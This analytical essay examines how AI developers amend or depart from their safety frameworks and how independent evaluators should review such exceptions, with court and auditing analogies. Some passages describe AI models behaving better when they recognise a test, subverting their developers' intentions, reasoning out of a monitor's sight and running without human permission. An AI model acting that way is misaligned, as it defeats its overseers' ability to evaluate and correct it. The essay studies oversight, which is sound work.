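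By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had adopted its present definition of a "highly capable" model, which covers replacing its research staff as well as dramatically accelerating AI progress. Acceleration now means that the rate of progress doubles, or that Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

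In Anthropic's example, developers triple their computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and would rise from 81 to 144 if the fastest sustained gain had been 12 a year instead of 9.

Anthropic also expressly excluded one case from the threshold. If a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress, and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress. The threshold would still not be crossed, because the overall rate had not risen. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. The choice is defensible, and letting AI meet the threshold by replacing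 staff may make it easier to reach in some circumstances. But Anthropic was redefining the point at which its own extra duties begin while it was building models that might reach it.

### The July 2026 index

These cases come from two companies, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index suggests the pattern is wider. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the July edition. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

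For its 2025 editions, the institute collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts graded each company. Such grades can show that several developers have loosened their rules, but they are less useful for judging a particular change, because experts working from public documents cannot see what a company knew when it made the change or whether the old rule had done any good.

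### Checking a decision against the earlier text

A reviewer can look for undeclared departures by checking whether a decision would have breached the version of the commitments in force when work on the model began, before the developer knew how the model would perform or which rule would get in its way. If so, the developer should have to give reasons, as it would for a waiver.

The release of Claude Opus 4 probably fails this test. Until May 14, 2025, the security standard covered sophisticated insiders who were not working for a state, and work on the model must have begun well before then. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not realistically have stopped such people in time, the release would have breached the stricter reading of the earlier text. Before the release, Anthropic would then have had to defend its argument about theft to someone who could ask how many employees had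 access to the weights.

The test does not help with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and did not change before the release, so asking whether the model breached the earlier text only restates the dispute. A reviewer needs evidence of how OpenAI read the text before the case arose, such as minutes, training material or an earlier decision. If OpenAI had written down its narrower reading in 2025, the critics would have much less to complain about. A reading deserves more suspicion when it first appears in a document published with the release it permits.

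The missing risk tiers show a different weakness. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, only weeks after publishing the framework that introduced the tiers, so work on the model had almost certainly begun before then. The earlier framework had no tiers to assign, so a reviewer who applied only that version would pass the release. Reviewers therefore have to apply both versions.

Anthropic's rewrite is harder to test because it was not tied to one release. For each model that Anthropic began before February 24, 2026 and released afterwards, the reviewer would have to determine whether it could automate an entry-level researcher's work. If it could, the old policy required an affirmative case. The current policy no longer requires Anthropic to answer that question, so the reviewer might have to run the old assessment from scratch. For any model begun after that date, version 3.0 is itself the earlier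 text, so a developer that weakens its rules well in advance will pass the test however far it lowers them.

The test also depends on a date that the developer controls. Companies build new models on top of old ones, so a company could claim that work on a model began the day after a convenient amendment. A safer test would use the text in force when the developer released its previous major model, a date anyone can look up.

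The opposite error is to flag a developer that has honestly corrected a bad rule. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had used the extra time to get better results, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Both decisions fail the test or come close, and neither seems to have made anyone less safe.

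A failed test is therefore a reason to open a merits review, and the developer may well win it. The reviewer can ask when staff first noticed the problem with the rule, and whether they would have changed it if no model had been waiting. The developer can make the review easier by applying the amendment only to models it has not yet started and declaring an exception for the one in progress. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it listed its shortfalls alongside the new policy. If it had treated Opus 4 the same way, it could still have released the model in May 2025, but it would have had to say that its security fell short of the standard it had published in March.

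## How far a reviewer should defer to the developer

A developer defending an exception, or an undeclared departure from its commitments, will usually offer a mixture of measurements, predictions and opinions. A reviewer can't redo all of that work, and the developer is better placed to judge some of it. The reviewer therefore has to decide how much to take on trust in each part of the case.

### Four standards of review

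Suppose a developer says that it must release a model before testing ends, because a month's delay would leave hospitals open to attack. Under the weakest standard, the reviewer accepts the claim after checking only that someone authorized to make it has done so. This adds almost nothing to self-certification.

A reviewer who checks good faith asks whether the developer believes its own reason. If emails show that staff picked the release date to suit a large customer and thought of the hospitals afterwards, the claim fails. It also fails if the release could not help hospitals, for example because none of them will have access. An honest mistake passes, so this standard would have cleared the NASA managers who kept flying the shuttle.

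Under the next stricter standard, the reviewer checks that the decision was reasonable and proportionate. It asks whether a careful developer could have reached the same conclusion from the evidence, and whether the exception goes further than the reason for it requires. The reviewer may approve a decision that it would not have made itself.

Under the strongest standard, the reviewer weighs the evidence, gathers more if necessary and reaches its own decision, treating the developer's view as one expert opinion among others. This should stop more unjustified exceptions than weaker standards would, but it requires the most time and access, and a reviewer that understands the model less well than the developer can introduce new errors.

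### Courts and governments that judge their own exceptions

In 2016 Russia required lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan to enter Russia through Belarus, and it banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia relied on an exception that lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. It argued that these words made it the only judge, and that the WTO panel hearing the dispute had no power to examine its claim.

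In its 2019 report, Russia – Traffic in Transit, the panel rejected Russia's argument that nobody could review its claim to the exception. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found one in the conflict between the two countries since 2014. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided that Russia did so in good faith, but said that a country must explain those interests more fully the further a situation is from armed conflict. The panel ruled for Russia after finding that the restrictions were at least plausible as a way to protect those interests, and left it to Russia to judge whether they were necessary.

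The International Court of Justice also relied on good faith, in Djibouti v. France (2008). Djibouti had asked for the French case file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty allowed either country to refuse such a request if it considered that compliance would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court held that this gave France very wide discretion, but France had to use it in good faith and for a reason the treaty allowed. A French investigating judge had objected that the file contained intelligence documents, and the Court accepted that objection.

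France still lost on one point, because the treaty required reasons for any refusal and France gave none in its letter to Djibouti. Djibouti learned the reasons only during the lawsuit, which the Court considered too late. The Court said that giving reasons helps a state show its good faith and helps the requesting state see whether a modified request might succeed.

British judges examined a government more closely in the Belmarsh case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United Kingdom gave itself the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. To do so, it had to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 2004, eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then the country's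 highest court, accepted that there was an emergency, though some had doubts. They saw whether an emergency existed as largely a political judgement.

Most of the judges did not defer to the government on whether detention was proportionate. Some suspects were British citizens, and the government was dealing with them without the power to detain them indefinitely. It also let the foreign suspects go free if they left the country, and two had done so. The government therefore had to explain why the threat from foreigners required indefinite detention when the threat from British suspects did not. Seven of the eight judges who accepted that there was an emergency found that it had not explained this, and one dissented. The ninth judge, Lord Hoffmann, ruled against the government because he saw no such emergency, and did not decide whether detention was proportionate. In 2009 the European Court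 of Human Rights agreed with the majority that there was an emergency and that the detention was disproportionate. It also found that some of the men could not fairly challenge their detention, because the decisive evidence was secret and the allegations they could see were too general to answer.

The WTO panel was strict about whether there was an emergency and lenient about whether the measures were necessary, while the British judges were lenient about the emergency and strict about necessity. Much of the difference comes from the texts. Trade law lets a state take action "which it considers" necessary, whereas the Convention allows only what the situation strictly requires. Another reason is that the British case concerned men's liberty rather than a rail freight route.

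A reviewer could apply the WTO panel's approach to a safety framework. Under OpenAI's clause on rivals, the reviewer would independently check the facts about the rival, but would ask only whether OpenAI's view of the added risk was honest and plausible.

### Where the analogy with companies fails

Deferring to a developer as much as courts defer to governments would be too lenient, because some of the courts' reasons do not apply to companies. The British judges let the government and Parliament decide whether there was an emergency partly because both answer to voters for such decisions, and a chief executive does not. A developer does know its model better than outsiders do, much as a government knows its intelligence. That is a reason to defer to it on how the model behaves, but not on how much danger other people should have to accept.

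States negotiate a treaty and accept that the others may use its exceptions, whereas a developer writes both the rule and the exception, so the public has never agreed to let the developer judge when an exception applies. If the wording is ambiguous, it seems better to ask what an informed reader would have understood on the day the developer published it than to read every ambiguity against the developer, because developers would then write vaguer promises.

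Courts also hear from an opponent. Ukraine, Djibouti and the detainees all had lawyers whose job was to find flaws in the other side's case. A review of an AI developer may have nobody in that role, and a reviewer that questions only the developer will tend to hear one side. The reviewer can partly make up for this by having one of its own staff argue against the exception.

Finally, a wrong refusal usually harms a company less than it could harm a country. If the British judges had been wrong about detention, people might have died in an attack. If a reviewer wrongly holds back a model, the company usually loses revenue and a few weeks. Except in emergencies, this is a reason for reviewers to defer less to companies than courts defer to states.

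### What reviewers of AI developers examine now

Anthropic's two outside reviews differ widely in how far they defer to the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the yearly compliance review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer in effect accepts the company's claim about the merits of an exception.

The external review of Risk Reports goes much further. The reviewer has to say whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. The reviewer also assesses what Anthropic removed from the public version, including whether the stated reasons are acceptable, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. The reviewer can reach its own conclusions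 on all of this, but Anthropic still decides what to do.

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. In the first, on the risk of sabotage, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation, and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

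The most detailed criticism came in May, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

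The lowest answer the survey offered on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent and one who put it at 0.1 percent would have chosen the same answer. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

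METR also found a gap in the argument. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people still chose the direction of research. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. The March review also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. A reviewer assessing an exception before release has no such record, so the developer's own case has to be good enough.

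When a developer's case has gaps, a reviewer can reasonably think the developer is right and still send the request back. The International Court of Justice treated France similarly, accepting its refusal but holding that it had broken its duty to explain. If reviewers routinely fill the gaps themselves, developers have little reason to prepare a better case.

How much a reviewer can question also depends on what it sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only that material can test the argument but has to accept most of the facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the same risk assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an outside check. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5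 before its release in September but stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Customers therefore cannot assume that a developer kept its commitments just because METR tested its model.

In November METR published a deeper study, for which Anthropic shared benchmark scores of unreleased models and let METR interview researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

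That disagreement is central for a reviewer of commitments because thresholds determine which duties apply, though it is minor for a reader who wants to know only how dangerous the models were. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Under the policy, though, a model reaches that threshold only "if we [Anthropic] determine" that it has. This wording works much like "which it considers" in trade law. The WTO panel would not have let it settle whether the pace of progress had doubled, which is a question of fact, even if it is hard to measure.

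Outsiders can't easily settle it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but thought it the right trade-off. He promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy. The Strasbourg ruling on secret evidence suggests that the public version in such cases should at least be specific enough for a knowledgeable outsider to dispute it. METR partly met this standard by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

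METR has also set the question itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it asked whether AI agents inside several companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. That is close to deciding afresh, although METR was assessing the level of risk rather than any company's exception. Anthropic's chief executive now wants outsiders to have the final say on some decisions. Under the proposal, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

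### Turning a framework into checks

Even a compliance reviewer, who doesn't judge the merits, needs something definite to check. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to get it. The reviewer can work directly from the framework's text, or translate the text into controls, which are specific requirements the company has either implemented or not. The reviewer can also translate the text into processes and assess how mature each one is, for example whether testers follow a written method every time or improvise. Homewood and colleagues recommend working from the text only as a minimal approach, and using controls for anything more ambitious.

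Some of Anthropic's governance promises convert easily, while one of its promises about safeguards does not:

| Promise | Control | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | At least 200 people had access to each final report | Access list and logs |
| Give staff more than one person to whom they can report a breach | One recipient is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Organisation chart and a trial report |
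| Update the board every quarter on reported breaches | Four updates a year, including reports that proved unfounded | Board papers and the file of reports |
| Make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk | None until someone defines "strong" and "significantly" | Depends on the definition |

For the last promise, writing the control means interpreting the commitment. A developer that writes the control after a problem arises can choose a version that it passes. The developer therefore needs to write its controls before a case arises, and the reviewer should see when each one was written and last changed. If OpenAI had turned its rule on misalignment safeguards into a control in 2025, it would have had to decide then whether the rule depended on long-range autonomy.

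A framework also needs controls for exceptions. A basic set would require a written request that names the commitment, a decision by an authorised person before the developer makes the exception, an end date, and proof that the safeguard was restored. The reviewer can check all four without judging whether the exception was wise.

The exceptions a reviewer finds depend partly on where it starts looking. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four sources of information: documents setting out how a company means to govern itself, records of how it carries out its policies, interviews about what staff actually do, and technical information from its systems. A reviewer that starts with the file of approved exceptions will miss any that nobody filed. Starting with the technical records lets it list every model in use, see which filters were running on each date, and ask for the paperwork wherever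 a filter was off. Interviews can reveal more, since employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management, although others may hold back for fear of the consequences.

### A request to help network defenders

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in common network equipment, and about 2,500 organisations are exposed. A developer's framework requires a filter that stops its model from writing working attack code. The developer wants to switch the filter off for 30 days for 300 analysts at 30 security firms, who need such code to find out which machines are vulnerable.

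A request like this is realistic. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until it had stronger safeguards in June. Some frameworks already provide for such requests. For example, Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include filter exemptions for trusted users. The framework in the invented case has no such clause, so the developer is asking for a waiver.

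The request contains four kinds of claim, and the reviewer should not treat them alike:

| Claim | Kind | Standard | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filter blocks work that the defenders need to do | Fact | Decide afresh | A random sample of their requests, which the reviewer reruns |
| Attackers are unlikely to get hold of an account within 30 days | Forecast | Reasonable | The developer's assumptions and its record of stolen accounts |
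| No narrower form of access would be enough | Necessity | Reasonable and proportionate | A short trial of the alternatives |
| The benefit is worth the risk to everyone else | Value | Decide afresh, by someone with public authority | The remaining choice in plain terms, and any limit set by law |

The developer says the filter blocks 40 percent of the defenders' legitimate requests. The reviewer runs a random sample of 100 of those requests with the filter on, and it blocks 20. If the true rate were 40 percent, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would have so few blocked requests. The reviewer can reject the figure without accusing anyone of lying, since the developer may have counted only the requests that led to complaints. The reviewer also has to confirm that the attacks are happening. If a government agency has already issued a warning, one sentence of explanation is enough. If only the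 developer has seen the attacks, the reviewer needs the records, much as the WTO panel asked for more explanation where an emergency was less obvious.

A reviewer can check whether the developer's conclusion follows from its assumptions, even though nobody can verify a forecast in advance and the reviewer's own guess may be no better than the developer's. The developer puts the chance that attackers take over any one account during the 30 days at 0.1 percent, and concludes that a leak is very unlikely. But with 300 accounts, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, if the accounts are equally secure and the risks are independent. The developer's conclusion is therefore unreasonable even if its estimate for each account is right. Limiting each firm to one account would lower the chance to about 3 percent.

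The reviewer should press hardest on whether the exception is necessary, because a developer under pressure tends to compare its plan with doing nothing. It estimates that the defenders could protect 2,000 organisations in 30 days without the filter and 1,400 with it, a gain of 600. But it could also leave the filter on and exempt only code for this one flaw, for a single analyst at each firm. Suppose a two-day trial suggests that this would protect 1,900. Switching the filter off completely for all 300 analysts would then protect only 100 more. The reviewer can also borrow a question from the Belmarsh judges and ask why the other firms can't deal with the flaw with the filter on, if the developer's own security team is doing so.

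The two weaker standards still have some use. The reviewer can accept the developer's figure for its project costs, because nothing depends on that figure. The reviewer should check the developer's good faith by reading its contracts with the firms. If they offer unfiltered access at a discount from day 31, the developer may not be planning to end the exception.

If the reviewer can't determine whether an important claim is true, the filter should stay on, because the developer made the promise and is best placed to produce the evidence.

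The question of value is now much smaller than it was in the request. People with almost any view of the risks would favour the narrow exemption, so the reviewer can approve it if it meets the other conditions for a justified exception, such as publicity and an end date. Protecting the last 100 organisations would mean giving 300 people a model that writes every kind of attack code, with a one-in-four chance that an attacker gets in. Neither the developer's knowledge of the model nor the reviewer's skill in reviewing evidence entitles them to make that choice for the people at risk. If the law sets a limit, the reviewer can apply it. Otherwise, the reviewer should put the choice to a public authority in those terms, while the defenders start work with the narrow exemption.

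## Who can review, and what independence requires

The reviewer in the last example could reject the developer's figure of 40 percent for blocked requests because it risked nothing by doing so. If the developer had hired it and could replace it the next year, the reviewer might have found a reason to accept the figure.

### The parts of independence

Independence depends on who selects the reviewer, who pays it, what other business it does with the developer, what it may see, and who controls what it publishes. A reviewer can be independent in some of these respects but not others, so readers learn little from an announcement that only calls the reviewer "independent".

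How a developer selects its reviewer matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each reviewer approves 20 percent of unjustified exceptions, and their errors are independent. A developer that asks five of them in turn and publishes only a favorable answer has a 67 percent chance of getting an unjustified exception approved. It would lose most of this advantage if it had to name every reviewer it asked.

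A fee that depends on the finding threatens a reviewer's independence, and so does a flat fee when the developer decides whether to renew the contract. The reviewer's other business can matter more than the fee. A firm that earns $1 million from a review and $50 million from helping customers use the developer's products has a strong reason to review the developer favorably.

Even an unpaid reviewer needs the developer's models and records, and relying on the developer for access can compromise independence as a fee can. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, says that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the break-in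 at Hugging Face but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stand by their findings, but said that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. Any reviewer who hopes to be invited back probably feels the same pressure.

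If the developer controls publication, it can release the favourable reports and hold back the others. A published approval is then weak evidence for much the same reason that self-certification is.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Pollution control offers good experimental evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by a private environmental auditor, whom each plant used to choose and pay. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

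The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a new system for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

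Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Out of 100 such plants, 93 would have received a clean report, and at least 52 of those 93, or 56 percent, would have been over the limit. That is close to the 59 percent rate among all plants, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant complied.

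Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the regulator didn't need to find more honest auditors.

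The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. The lesson also applies less to judging whether an exception was worth its risk, because nobody can remeasure that the way an engineer can measure a chimney again or a second evaluator can rerun a test of a filter.

Gujarat also had many auditors to draw from, whereas few organisations can assess the most capable AI models. But even a random draw among four qualified evaluators would stop a developer from picking the one it expects to be lenient. Repeat checks would require only that a second evaluator with the same access rerun, say, one test in ten.

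### The evaluators' conditions

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

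The letter sets conditions for most parts of independence. A developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment contingent on its findings. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, but excluding the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. They should control their own reports and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact a report to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, but only within a time limit. It should also admit several evaluating organisations and let them say where they disagree.

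The signatories ask for less than the Gujarat researchers tried. They would let the developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. They ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which a common pool could provide, but they don't insist on a pool. Some signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, which gives them an interest in wide access and steady funding. That is no reason to reject the conditions, but it may help explain why they don't ask for anyone to re-check the evaluators.

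### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, which would include finding undeclared exceptions.

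Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", so the company accepts that paying its reviewer directly is not the best arrangement. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint group to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. This relationship is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on commercial ties.

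Accenture's size helps its independence, because losing one client's evaluation fees would hardly threaten it, whereas a small firm might not survive the loss. The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A firm with several developers as clients depends less on each one, but it could lose all of them if it became known for harsh reports.

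On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also sets out what the company thinks an evaluator needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four criteria:

- expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims
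- financial and operational independence, which rules out holding shares in the company
- enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish observations without prior restriction

Evaluators can bring expertise and some independence, but only Anthropic can give them access and the freedom to publish, which it does in three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

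Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

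These are good terms for publication, but the limits on access could affect a review of an exception. Suppose Anthropic wanted to drop one safeguard, arguing that another program reads the model's written reasoning and would catch any misbehaviour. That program could miss misbehaviour if the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down, which depends partly on the model's architecture. Without access to the architecture, METR would have to test the claim from outside or take Anthropic's word for it.

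SecureBio's position is weaker because it lacks the freedom to publish that Anthropic lists as necessary. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. This is partly reasonable, because a newcomer can misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But Anthropic could address those risks with rights to comment on reports and redact secrets, so it is unclear why it also needs a right to refuse publication.

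Bargaining may have partly shaped METR's terms. The Indian Express, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, and that Anthropic had become more flexible by October 8. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but it would tie each evaluator to one company and make it harder to notice when one developer's safeguards are worse than another's.

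### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic on employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that American AI companies signed in September, and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

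Reviewers with selected access are more likely to miss undeclared exceptions than reviewers with employee-level access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. But if OpenAI had skipped a safeguard in a smaller run, METR would have no reason to come across it. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so an exception to a rule about public release would also be outside their main focus.

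Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing four claims. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and another is that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

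One of Apollo's terms would weaken a review of exceptions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had verbally waived a test, and no document recorded this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because one employee may be mistaken and the company should have a chance to answer. But it could answer in the report itself, without deciding whether the employee's statement appears.

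Goodfire is harder to regard as a reviewer. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be valuable, but a firm helping to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the run.

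### Doubts about METR

METR plays a larger part in these arrangements than any other evaluator, so its own ties matter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Several of its funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent large sums on AI risk research. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

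Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more specific allegation, which Protos did not verify. The newsletter writer Kevin Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help finance foundations that support METR. Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving.

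METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Donors fund it, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests and also uses in its research and engineering. This answer addresses payment by the companies but does not fully address the allegation about donors. METR could reduce that doubt by saying which of its large donors, if any, hold a stake in a company it reviews.

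METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. METR has publicly told Anthropic that its arguments were inadequate, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports another unwelcome finding from November. After comparing Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data, METR wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. No company wants investors to read that its risk report gave too mild a picture, even if they like to hear of fast progress.

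Social ties are harder to rule out than payments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

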